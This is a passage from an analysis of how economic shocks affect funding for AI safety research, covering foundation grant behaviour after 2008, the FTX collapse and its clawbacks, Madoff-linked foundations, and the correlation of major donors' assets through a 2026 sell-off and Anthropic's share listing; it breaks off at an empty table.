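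The estimate of 2009 giving turned out to be too low. The Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011) put giving in 2010 at $45.7 billion, virtually unchanged from 2009 and 2.1% below 2008. Grants must therefore have fallen by only about 2% in 2009, which makes the pass-through (the percentage fall in grants divided by the percentage fall in endowments) 0.12 instead of 0.49.

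Independent foundations, which include most family foundations, are a better guide to endowed giving than the national total, which includes donated medicine. They gave $32.5 billion in 2010, less than 1% below 2009. That implies they cut giving by 3% to 4% in 2009, after their assets fell 19.2%, a pass-through of 0.15 to 0.2.

Other forecasts made during the crisis were also too pessimistic. In *New Financial Realities*, Craig used the past relationship between assets and grants to predict that giving would fall by about 6.5% between 2007 and 2009. Revised figures show that giving rose by about 3%, because foundations increased their grants in 2008 while their assets were falling.

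California differed from the national average. The USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *California Foundations* shows that foundation assets in the state fell by 14% in 2008 and giving fell by almost 10% in 2009, about two thirds as much. Giving was still slightly lower in 2011 than in 2008.

Nationally, grants took about three years to return to their 2008 peak, before adjusting for inflation. The Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Lost Ground to Inflation in 2011* (2012) estimated that year's giving at $46.9 billion, just above the peak. The Lausanne Movement's *Key Facts on US Foundations* put 2013 giving at $54.7 billion, a record even after adjusting for inflation.

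Part of that recovery came from new foundations and new gifts, which did not necessarily help the groups that had lost grants. *Foundation Assets Reach Highest Level Since Downturn*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that assets at 66 large foundations were still 16.6% below their 2007 level in 2013, and grants were 6.5% lower. The pass-through over those six years was 0.39, at least double the one-year figure for independent foundations.

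### Why reported losses range from 17% to 28%

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Taking a Big Hit* (2009) reported a much larger loss of assets, a median of 28% at 60 large grantmakers. The two figures differ mainly because they cover different foundations. The 17% is the fall in the total assets of all US foundations, including new ones and those that received large gifts. It also includes corporate foundations, which lost 7%, and community foundations, which raise money from many local donors and lost 12.5%. Lawrence and Mukai found a median loss of 28.4% at the 25 largest foundations, almost the same as the Chronicle's figure.

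Accounting dates also affect the reported losses, because share prices fell fastest in late 2008, after some foundations had closed their books. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Financial Assets at Big Foundations Were Affected by the Financial Market's Decline* (2009) lists a loss of only 3% for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation whose financial year ended in June. Craig, the fund's chief operating officer, reports an investment return of −27% for the calendar year. The Ford Foundation had lost 20% by the end of September and about 30% by the end of December.

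A typical large endowment therefore lost more than 17%, so a pass-through calculated from that figure is too high. Craig's sample of 89 endowments had an average return of −25.3% in 2008. If independent foundations as a whole lost that much, their pass-through was about 0.14.

### The 5% rule and payout averaging

Most US private foundations must distribute 5% of their assets each year, counting grants and some charitable expenses. This rule stops foundations from hoarding, but gives grantees little protection in a crash because the minimum falls with the foundation's assets. *Grantmakers Describe the Impact of the Economic Crisis on Their Giving* (McGill and Lawrence, 2009) uses the example of a foundation that has $100 million and gives away $5 million. If its assets fall to $75 million and it still gives $5 million, its payout rate rises to 6.7%, although the rule now requires only $3.75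 million. A foundation that paid out more than 5% in earlier years can also count the excess towards a later year's minimum.

Many foundations protect grantees with their own rule, setting the grants budget as a percentage of average assets over several years. Suppose a foundation gives away 5% of its average assets over the last three years. Its assets have been steady at 100, then fall to 72 and stay there.

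| Year after the fall | Average assets | Grants | Cut from the original level | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 4.5 | 9% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 81 | 4.1 | 19% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 72 | 3.6 | 28% | 1 |

Averaging only delays the cut. Under the rule, grantees receive 1.4 more in total than if grants were cut to 3.6 immediately, which is a little over three months of the original grants. That gives them enough time to look for another funder, but not to wait out a long slump.

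Basing grants on a three-year average of assets protects them much better when a boom precedes the crash. Total US foundation assets were $550.6 billion in 2005, $614.7 billion in 2006 and $682.2 billion in 2007, an average of $616 billion. When 2008 replaced 2005 in the calculation, the average rose to $621 billion. A foundation whose assets followed the national total could therefore have kept its grants level in 2009 by applying its usual formula. Likewise, if soaring AI shares took a donor's assets from 40 to 70 to 100 and the assets then halved to 50, the three-year average would rise from 70 to 73. However, averaging also makes grants grow more slowly during the boom.

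Sources disagree about how many foundations based their budgets on assets averaged over several years. Craig thought most perpetual foundations used the average of the previous 12 quarters. In the Foundation Center's survey, about four in five foundations set their budgets mainly from their assets, but only a little over a quarter of those used an average over several years. About half used the previous year's assets alone.

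Trustees could also override an averaging policy. The Ralph M. Parsons Foundation in Los Angeles used a five-year average and lost 37% of its assets. If its assets had previously been steady, the formula would have cut grants by about 7%, but Parsons planned to cut them by 27%. Its chief executive, Wendy Garen, told *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* that giving more would threaten the endowment, and that needs might be even greater in three or four years.

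The Commonwealth Fund planned to spread its cuts over three years. Unless markets recovered, Craig expected it to reduce spending by about 15%, then by another 10%, then by another 8%. The first cut would have been just over half of the 27% the fund had lost, but all three compound to about 30%, slightly more than the whole loss.

### Choices that kept grants up

Since fewer than half of foundations averaged their assets, much of the stability in 2009 must have come from deliberate decisions. Nearly two in five foundations told the Foundation Center that they had drawn on their endowments to support their grants budgets. More than two thirds had cut administrative costs through measures such as salary freezes or layoffs, often to free money for grants.

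Donors also kept giving money to foundations. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller and his wife Fiona gave their foundation $705 million in 2009, and the John Templeton Foundation received $573 million from its founder's estate. The Gates Foundation, the largest in the country, raised its giving from about $2.8 billion to $3 billion. According to the first estimates, grants from all other foundations fell by 9.4%.

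Higher payout rates did not always mean larger grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tightening Their Belts* reports that the Packard Foundation planned to give away at least 7% of its assets in 2009 and still cut its grants by a fifth. The table compares eight foundations' asset losses with the changes in their grants for 2009. The changes are planned, except the Gates Foundation's, which is based on its reported giving.

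| Foundation | Change in assets, 2008 | Change in grants, 2009 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | −23% | +7% | below 0 |
| MacArthur | −29% | none | 0 |
| Robert Wood Johnson | −27% | −4% | 0.14 |
| Hewlett | −36% | −5% to −7% | about 0.17 |
| Daniels | −29% | −14% | 0.49 |
| Packard | −32% | −20% | 0.63 |
| Kellogg | −22% | −14% | 0.64 |
| Parsons | −37% | −27% | 0.72 |

The size of the loss explains little of this variation. Hewlett and Parsons lost almost the same share of their assets, but Parsons planned a cut about four times as deep. A field with two or three effective funders can't rely on such decisions averaging out, as a field with thousands of funders can.

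Grants also became harder to plan around. About a fifth of the foundations in the *Chronicle*'s survey had cancelled, delayed or spread out payments to charities. Garen expected new organisations to find it harder to start, because Parsons would concentrate on helping well-managed groups survive. Nonprofit Quarterly, which compared surveys by 15 regional associations of grantmakers, found that many funders intended to make fewer multi-year grants. Young organisations, which include many AI safety groups, can therefore be in serious trouble even when total grants fall by only 2%.

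Foundations do not appear to have made a large general shift to emergency relief during the crisis. By March 2009 the Foundation Center had tracked nearly $140 million in grants and other support in response to the crisis, about 0.3% of a year's foundation giving, though this counts only support that funders had announced. A few foundations did change course sharply. El Pomar, in Colorado, raised the share of its grants for needy people from 30% to about 50%, and partly paid for this by shrinking a fellowship programme from 20 places to 12. If a funder with many causes put relief first, it might cut training programmes for AI safety researchers in the same way.

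### The Starr Foundation's single holding

The Starr Foundation in New York received its endowment from Cornelius Vander Starr, the founder of the insurer American International Group (AIG). In 2003 Insurance Observer put the foundation's assets at $3.2 billion, all in AIG stock, and its grants at about $220 million a year.

AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that insured other companies against losses on mortgage-linked investments. When those investments failed in 2008, AIG needed a government rescue and its shares lost about 97% of their value. The foundation's president, Florence Davis, said it had sold two thirds of its AIG shares between 2006 and 2008. It still lost $1.7 billion during 2008, almost 57% of its assets, and was left with $1.3 billion. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that the foundation sued AIG in May 2008 for at least $300 million, alleging that AIG had misrepresented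 its exposure to the swaps.

The foundation had given nearly $200 million in 2006, according to NYU Law's *Davis '79 talks to The New York Times*. Giving the same amount each year would have used up 15% of its $1.3 billion in assets annually. Davis expected the foundation to honour existing commitments but make smaller new grants, and it announced a reduction for 2009.

The foundation's grants have never returned to their old level. Granted AI, a grant-search service, puts them at between $71 million and $101 million a year from 2019 to 2024, when its assets were $1.36 billion. Both grants and assets were then roughly half or less of what they had been before the crisis, so in the long run grants fell about in proportion to assets (a pass-through of about one). Averaging could not have prevented this, because it helps most when prices recover before the bad years dominate the average, and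 AIG's share price never came close to recovering.

Foundations that hold mostly one stock do not always lose this much. The Lilly Endowment had about 95% of its assets in shares of the drug company Eli Lilly and lost 29%, about as much as a typical diversified foundation. Demand for medicines held up in the crisis, whereas AIG's business helped cause it. Donors who hold AI shares would be in a position like Starr's if the next crash began with AI companies, and might be closer to Lilly's if it began elsewhere.

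### How living donors differ

A living donor who gives from personal wealth has no legal minimum payout and usually no averaging formula. A donor who plans to give everything away also has no need to preserve an endowment. Craig expected funders that were spending down their assets to increase their grants during the crisis, because they had more freedom than perpetual foundations. Craig expected perpetual foundations that worked on long-term social problems to cut grants fairly quickly to protect their future work.

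The plans of foundations with living donors varied widely. The Ellison Medical Foundation, which was supported by the software billionaire Larry Ellison and distributed all its money every year, planned to raise its grants by 50% in 2009. The Broad Foundations, funded by the businessman Eli Broad and his wife Edythe, planned to raise theirs by 33% after losing 17% of their assets. The Lenfest Foundation, funded by a cable television entrepreneur, planned to cut its grants by 39%. Three cases can't establish an average, but they show that a donor without a formula may respond much more or much less generously than an endowed foundation.

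Two broader figures suggest that money from living donors is less stable. Gifts and bequests to independent foundations fell by 23% in 2008, from $31.3 billion to $24.1 billion, while those foundations' assets fell by 19%. If giving fell in response to the fall in assets, it fell by about 1.2% for each 1% fall in assets, within the same year. The comparison is rough, because a few very large gifts can move the total and bequests don't come from living donors. But it is consistent with donors postponing gifts of shares when prices are low.

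Community foundations, which depend on continuing donations, also cut their giving more than endowed ones. Their giving fell by 2.1% in 2010 to $4.1 billion, which implies that it had already fallen by about 7% in 2009. Their pass-through was therefore a little over one half, around three times that of independent foundations. Grantmakers that pass on living donors' money, as several in AI safety do, may resemble community foundations more than Ford or MacArthur. Some AI safety donors have also used rules that make giving less stable. Tallinn tied his minimum giving to the lowest price of ether in the year, so it reflected the worst moment of a crash, which an averaging rule would have smoothed out.

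If AI safety's donors lost half their wealth, grants would fall by 7.5%, or $42 million of the 2025 total, at the independent foundations' pass-through of 0.15. They would fall by 27%, or $150 million, at the community foundations' 0.54, and by 60%, or $332 million, at the ratio of 1.2 for new gifts.

The low figure is the hardest to apply here because it comes from a much smaller loss. A foundation that normally pays out 5% of its assets each year can keep its grants level after losing 28% of those assets by paying out 6.9% of what remains. After a 57% loss, it would have to pay out 11.6%.

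The pass-through from endowments to grants also does not measure cuts to planned growth. The Gates Foundation increased its grants in 2009 but by less than it had intended before the crash. The same could happen in AI safety, whose funders expected to more than triple their giving in 2026.

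## What happened to AI safety groups when FTX collapsed in 2022

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety research lost a donor whose wealth disappeared almost completely within about a week. The foundations that cut their grants after 2008 still had most of their assets. Other funders replaced part of the FTX money, but several groups had to return grants they had already received, and at least one of them had already spent the money.

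### Under nine months from launch to bankruptcy

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had decided to earn as much as he could and give it away, and in 2022 his wealth reached an estimated $24 billion. On 28 February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety as one of its main interests. The money came mostly from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Although the fund had four donors, all of them owed their wealth to FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research.

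The fund gave money away quickly. It accepted applications for three weeks, received about 1,700 and approved 69. It also gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually checked their choices within 72 hours. By mid-June, regrantors had chosen 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants. They could find promising people the fund's small staff had never heard of, many of whom probably had no other donor.

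In early November the news outlet CoinDesk reported on the financial ties between FTX and Alameda. Customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars that FTX no longer had. On the night of 10 November the Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned. They warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*). FTX, Alameda and dozens of related companies filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

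### What the totals count

Published totals for FTX's giving range from $132 million to more than $530 million, because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $132 million | The Future Fund's 262 grants and investments up to June 2022, for all causes |
| About $160 million | The Future Fund's commitments by autumn 2022, for all causes |
| $190 million | Donations by the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits |
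| More than $530 million | Money given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, including Anthropic |

The first two totals are consistent, because in June the fund expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which would have brought its total from $132 million to $157 million. Service (2022), in *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists*, could not establish how much of the $132 million the fund had paid out.

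The largest total, about $530 million, is the most misleading because it includes $500 million that FTX invested in Anthropic in exchange for shares. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article from December 2022, takes the total from *The New York Times*. The remaining $30 million or so matches the amount that, according to the article, the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. FTX had thus put roughly 17 times as much into Anthropic as into AI safety grants.

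By June the fund had made $20 million in AI grants, 15% of its total. It had given another $34 million to effective altruism, including groups that recruit or support AI safety researchers, so the field relied on the fund for somewhat more than $20 million.

### How a charity can owe money it has already spent

In a *clawback*, a bankruptcy estate recovers money that the bankrupt party paid out before it failed. The estate collects that party's assets to repay its creditors, in this case mostly FTX's customers. US law gives an estate two main ways to claw back payments.

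The first concerns *preferences*, which are payments that favor some creditors shortly before a bankruptcy and leave less for the others. The estate can usually recover preferences paid in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant from 13 August 2022. A preference has to pay off an existing debt, so an ordinary gift to a charity doesn't count, although a payment on a legally binding pledge might.

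The second, *fraudulent transfer*, is much more dangerous for charities. Federal law covers transfers from the previous two years, and many state laws cover the previous four. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. The estate can win by showing either that the donor intended to cheat creditors, or that the donor was insolvent and did not receive reasonably equivalent value in return. The second argument requires no proof of dishonesty. Since a donor receives nothing equivalent for a gift, it usually depends on whether the donor was insolvent at the time.

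A recipient who acted in good faith can keep a payment to the extent that they gave the bankrupt party something of value in return. A firm that sold computers to FTX can cite the computers as that value, but a charity can cite only its research, which benefited the public and gave FTX's creditors nothing they could sell. A 1998 law protects many donations by individuals, generally up to 15% of the donor's income for the year. It doesn't protect gifts from companies or gifts made with intent to defraud creditors, so it was little help to FTX's grantees.

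A charity that has already spent a donation can still face a claim for it, because the estate is owed a sum of money and can collect it from the charity's other assets. Suppose a research group spends $2 million a year, half of it from one donor, and has $500,000 in savings. If the donor stops giving, the savings cover the gap for six months. If the donor's bankruptcy estate also demands last year's $1 million, the group immediately owes twice its savings.

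Most such claims end in a settlement. The estate's lawyers demand repayment, the two sides exchange records, and they negotiate an amount based on how likely the charity is to lose in court and how much it could pay if it did. The bankruptcy court then approves the agreement, and the charity gets a release from further claims. An estate generally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so a group that had heard nothing from FTX's lawyers still faced a possible lawsuit until November 2024.

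Individuals and small groups had some practical protection. In one settlement, the estate acknowledged that it would have cost too much to sue many of the smaller recipients of FTX money that came through another charity. Those recipients might also have had legal defences that the charity lacked.

### What the groups paid back

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that then housed 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. The charities announced in December 2023 that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, had pointed out a court motion under which the American charity would pay $22.5 million. The British charity confirmed in Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay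 millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024) that it had paid $4.3 million.

The repayment nearly equals everything the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety, though much of the repaid money had originally gone to projects with other aims. Effective Ventures said the money came either from FTX originally or from a donor who knew and approved of its use. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). If so, some of the money that replaced FTX's grants went to FTX's creditors instead of new work.

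The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, had an easier choice. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), it had spent little of its $1.25 million grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. ARC concluded that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers and creditors and set it aside, but said it might reconsider if the customers were unexpectedly repaid in full. By 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate expected to repay most customers in full, with their claims valued at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022. ARC still returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs, after leaving the money unused for more than a year.

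The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and public advocacy, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate asked a court in October 2023 to make the center hand over records of the payments. The request doesn't mean that the center owed anything.

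Universities also returned money, which a rich university can do without closing a laboratory. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford would give back all its FTX gifts, about $5.5 million, most of which had been for work on pandemics.

Lightcone Infrastructure was in the worst position of these groups. It runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers publish and argue, and had received about $5 million from FTX. By the time the fraud became clear, it had spent the money or committed it in contracts, largely to renovate a property. It ran out of money in early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter. It asked its two largest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills.

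Lightcone also followed its lawyers' advice to ignore some of the estate's early messages, which Habryka later thought was a mistake. The estate filed a complaint and Lightcone eventually settled. Tallinn appears to have helped pay, based on a sentence from Lightcone that a critic called CinnasVerses quoted in an online discussion.

### Cancelled plans and stranded people

The payments to the estate are well documented, but there is much less evidence about research that stopped or people who left the field. The Future Fund's grant sizes may help show where to look for that evidence. Of its first 262 grants and investments, 41 were for $500,000 or more and accounted for $109 million. Another 119 were for less than $50,000 and totaled $2 million, an average of about $17,000 each.

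Other donors could have replaced those 119 grants for less than the cost of a single large grant, but judging them would have been harder. The Future Fund had relied on its regrantors to judge such grants, and when it closed, the field lost their network as well as the money. Manifund started a smaller regranting programme in 2023.

Some recipients had already used their grants to pay rent or taxes, or to move to another city. A person who had paid income tax on a grant might be unable to return the full amount even if they had spent none of the rest. One recipient tried to return unspent money to the estate, got no reply, and planned to give it to Feeding America, a food charity. People also shared stories on effective altruism forums about groups that froze hiring and people who gave up plans to work on AI safety. These stories are plausible, but no one seems to have tracked the recipients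 systematically, so the number who left the field is unknown.

In September 2022 the Future Fund announced an essay contest on the future of AI, with prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views. The contest ended when the fund did. Open Philanthropy ran a similar but much smaller contest in 2023, with a top prize of $50,000 and $225,000 in total. People still wrote essays, but perhaps the larger prizes would have attracted more people from outside the field.

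In March 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure closed its shared offices in Berkeley, where many safety researchers worked. Its staff's doubts about the effective altruism movement after FTX were a major reason, so money alone doesn't explain the closure. In its late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone sought about $3 million for the next 12 months and said it depended on small donors more than in any previous year.

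Other groups did well. In May 2023, six months after losing its FTX funding, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Some people who lost their jobs found new ones in AI. Of the five who resigned from the Future Fund, Leopold Aschenbrenner later worked on safety at OpenAI and Avital Balwit joined Anthropic.

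Outside AI, a foundation funded by Bankman-Fried had promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemics. ProPublica had received a third of the money when the foundation put the rest on hold, as Beaty and Gamboa reported. ProPublica said it would continue the work with other resources, which a new safety group with one donor would not have had.

### The rescue and the higher bar

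On 16 November, five days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and groups working on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community (Bastian Stern, 2022, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). They could apply if the Future Fund had not paid what it had promised, or if they had received money from the fund and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors.

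Open Philanthropy would judge applications for this funding by the same standard as any others, and expected to reject some, possibly a sizeable fraction. It would give some weight to avoiding interruptions to projects, and would answer urgent cases first. It also asked other major donors who could commit at least $250,000 to share the cost. It did not promise a total sum, or assure people who wanted to return their grants that it would replace the money.

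Open Philanthropy also had less money, since Meta's share price had fallen by about two thirds during 2022. In November it paused most new commitments in AI safety and other work aimed at the long-term future. It resumed in January 2023 with a higher bar for how much good a grant must be expected to do per dollar. Under the new bar, it would have turned down some of its grants from the previous year and a half.

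The higher bar for grants spread the loss to people who had never taken FTX money. Suppose there are ten projects, each costing $1 million, and two funders that can together pay for all ten. If one funder fails and the other can afford only seven projects, the remaining funder should support the best seven, whoever paid for them before. A good FTX grantee may then be funded in place of a weaker group that had no connection to FTX.

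The shortage lasted through 2023. That summer, the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to many individual safety researchers, said it had much less money than it needed. Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for each dollar that others gave, up to $3.5 million. By then, many more people wanted to work on AI safety because ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. The shortage came partly from this higher demand, so it is hard to say how much FTX's collapse raised the bar for grants in 2023.

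### Two foundations that Madoff's fraud destroyed

Nonprofits had lost major donors to fraud before FTX collapsed. In December 2008, the investment manager Bernard Madoff admitted that his business was a fraud that paid older clients with newer clients' money. Two large American foundations closed almost immediately.

The JEHT Foundation in New York gave roughly $25 million a year, much of it for reforming prisons and juvenile justice. Its money came from Jeanne Levy-Church and Kenneth Levy-Church, whose wealth Madoff managed. The foundation stopped making grants a few days after his arrest and closed at the end of January 2009. Like the Future Fund, it depended on living donors with one vulnerable source of wealth, and it had no endowment to support grantees while they looked for other funders.

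The Picower Foundation had an endowment of about $1 billion, but Madoff managed it, so the money turned out not to exist. Many of its grants had gone to medical research, including brain research at MIT, and to human rights groups. The endowment gave no protection because it depended on Madoff, as the donor did.

Clawbacks followed in both cases, though in a different form. Some charities that invested with Madoff had withdrawn more than they put in. Hadassah, a Jewish women's organisation, agreed in 2010 to pay his bankruptcy trustee $45 million. The same year, the widow of Jeffry Picower, founder of the Picower Foundation, agreed to give up $7.2 billion that he had withdrawn over the years. She then used part of the family's remaining wealth to start another large foundation, but by then the old grantees had gone more than two years without their funder.

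Some of those grantees got emergency help, including from the Open Society Institute and Atlantic Philanthropies. Criminal justice reform had several other wealthy supporters, but many of them had just lost a quarter or more of their assets in the crash. Because those supporters had lost money too, the JEHT case is closer to a depression than FTX is. It also shows that a field can lose a specialist funder even when total foundation giving barely falls, as it did in 2009.

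### How 2022 differed from a depression

The pass-through at FTX was one for grants alone, because the donor lost everything and the grants stopped, and more than one if we include the money that groups returned. But this was the failure of a single donor, and three circumstances make it a poor basis for predicting the effects of a depression.

Other large donors could still give, including Tallinn and, despite their losses, Moskovitz and Tuna. A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. If a funder providing $25 million of a field's $100 million disappeared, the others could fill the gap by raising their grants by a third, from $75 million to $100 million. But if a depression also halved their wealth, at a pass-through of 0.5 they would cut their grants by a quarter, to about $56 million. To bring the field back to $100 million, they would have to give nearly 80% more than that reduced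 amount, with half their former wealth.

FTX also collapsed just before an AI boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Over the next year AI companies raised billions of dollars and hired safety researchers, and Britain set up its own body to test AI. A researcher who lost a grant in 2022 therefore had a better chance of finding other work in the field than they would have in a depression, when companies and governments might be cutting jobs too.

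The third difference is fraud, which makes FTX a worse case than a market crash. It brought lawsuits, legal bills and a loss of trust in the whole effective altruism movement. A donor whose shares halve can still cover grants made in earlier years, so nobody demands that money back. Grantees would also usually have more warning in a crash, because most donors would reduce their giving over months, whereas the Future Fund stopped overnight.

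The legal protection is incomplete because an estate can recover gifts without proving fraud if the donor was insolvent, and a depression makes insolvency more common. For example, a donor who had borrowed heavily against AI shares might keep making grants while owing more than the shares were worth. The law would protect some of the donor's personal gifts, but gifts from the donor's company would be much more exposed to recovery.

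FTX's most profitable spending on AI was the $500 million it paid for shares in Anthropic. In 2024 the estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to repay creditors. Anthropic kept the $500 million. Because it had given shares in exchange, the estate had something valuable to sell and little reason to pursue the company. The safety charities had received far less, but they could repay the estate only in cash.

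Although the estate made that profit, it sold early. The stake was about 8% of Anthropic in early 2024. If later share issues had halved that percentage, the stake would have been worth almost $60 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion listing value, or over 100 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. The estate couldn't have predicted that rise, and its customers were waiting for their money. A donor who has to sell during a crash to pay debts can miss a later recovery in the same way.

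## Whether the donors' assets fall together

When FTX failed, other donors could still give. A market crash would leave them less able to help if it hit Meta shares, AI companies and cryptocurrency at once. Those assets fell together in 2022. In autumn 2026 they fell together again on some of the worst days, but then moved in different directions. By early December Anthropic's shares were at a record high, while chip shares were falling and bitcoin was at its lowest price for more than two years.

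### Correlation and drawdown

*Correlation* measures how consistently two assets move together. It compares their percentage changes over the same days or months:

*ρ* = cov(*x*, *y*) / (*σ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ)

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the two assets tend to have above-average returns on the same days. Dividing it by their standard deviations, which measure how much each asset's returns vary, gives a result between −1 (they always move in opposite directions) and 1 (they always move together).

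*Drawdown* is the percentage fall from an asset's highest price to its lowest price afterwards. An asset with a drawdown of 50% must double in price to recover. Donors who sell shares at the lower price to pay for grants may never fully recover, because they have to sell more of them. Grants of $10 million take 100,000 shares at $100 but 200,000 at $50, and the donor no longer owns the extra 100,000 shares when the price rises.

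Correlation doesn't measure the size of a loss. Two assets can fall on the same days while one loses four times as much as the other.

Correlation also tends to rise in a panic. Suppose each asset's daily return has two parts: a market part that both assets share, with standard deviation *m*, and a separate part that depends on the company's own news, with standard deviation *s*. The correlation is then *m*²/(*m*² + *s*²). In a calm market with *m* at 1% and *s* at 2%, it is 0.2. If a panic raises *m* to 4%, the correlation rises to 0.8, even though *s* is unchanged. The field's 2.6 funders in 2026 are equivalent to two independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, but only 1.14 at 0.8, so having several donors protects the field less in a panic, when large losses are more likely.

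The market part can grow for several reasons. Investors who have borrowed to buy one asset may have to sell others to repay their lenders. A rise in interest rates makes safe bonds more attractive relative to risky assets. Losses in one market can make investors nervous about the rest. An analyst quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) thought a fall in cryptocurrency had "added extra pressure on risk".

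### Meta, Asana and cryptocurrency in 2022

The table gives approximate figures for the assets most closely linked to AI safety's donors at the time.

| Asset | Change during 2022 | Drawdown from 2021 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Meta shares | −64% | 77% |
| Asana shares | −82% | 90% |
| Bitcoin | −64% | 77% |
| Ether | −67% | 80% |

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 19% that year, so a donor with a typical mix of shares lost far less.

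Each asset had its own problems. Meta was spending heavily on virtual reality while competing with TikTok, and several cryptocurrency businesses collapsed, ending with FTX. But the US Federal Reserve also raised interest rates from near zero to more than 4%, which hurt all of them. Dustin Moskovitz's two best-known holdings, Meta and Asana, therefore did little to offset each other's losses, and Jaan Tallinn's cryptocurrency fell about as far as Meta's shares.

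Open Philanthropy cut its plans before FTX failed. In July 2022 it reduced its planned support for GiveWell's recommended charities that year from $500 million to $350 million, mainly because its assets had fallen. This was still more than the $300 million it had given in 2021. The November pause and the higher bar for grants that followed then affected AI safety, as Open Philanthropy had to account for both its own losses and the end of FTX's funding.

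The assets did not recover together. Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023, rising above their price at the start of 2022, but Asana's ended the year at about a quarter of their early-2022 price. Owning both did little to limit losses during the crash, but it reduced the risk of holding only the stock that stayed down.

### The sell-offs of July and autumn 2026

Chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026. Shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, recovered and reached an all-time high on 6 October. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia then lost 47.5% of its value, or more than $2.5 trillion, by 20 November. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 17.9%, and the S&P 500 by 11.6%.

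Investors had several worries. By some estimates, companies were on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes growing concern that the returns were coming too slowly. Credit was also tightening, voters had backed limits on data centres, and Nvidia faced a scandal over its chief executive and a reported investigation of its accounts.

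None of this meant that AI had stopped improving or that customers had stopped buying it. As Bomey notes, Nvidia had just reported very strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. This counts against the argument that donors can tolerate holding AI shares because the shares fall mainly when AI progress disappoints. A donor holding Nvidia shares would have lost almost half of that investment in six weeks, with little sign that the danger from AI had receded.

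None of the field's main donors is known for a large stake in Nvidia, so its share price matters here mostly as a sign of investors' confidence in AI. Meta's share price matters more. During trading on 20 November, Meta was down nearly 3% when Nvidia was down about 6% and Anthropic about 10%. Nvidia closed 14% lower that day.

### Anthropic's first eleven trading days

Anthropic listed on 19 November, in the middle of this sell-off, at an offer price of $83. The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $115.10, but closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). They fell 8.5% the next day and did not join a rally in other AI shares on 23 November.

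Anthropic's lowest close was $81.91 on 24 November, after a low of $75.61 during the day (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). Measured by closing prices, its drawdown was then about 16%, much smaller than Nvidia's. But from the first day's high to the low on 24 November, the price fell 34%.

The shares then rose for seven trading days in a row. They gained 15.86% on 30 November alone, to $106.45 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). On 3 December they rose 8.3% to a record close (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高*, 2026). The next morning they traded at $123.93, up 2.39% (第一财经, *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高*, 2026), which implies a previous close of about $121. They finished 4 December more than 4% higher (trend.at, *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag*, 2026), which implies a record close of about $126.

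The value of the 1.35 billion shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged changed as follows.

| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
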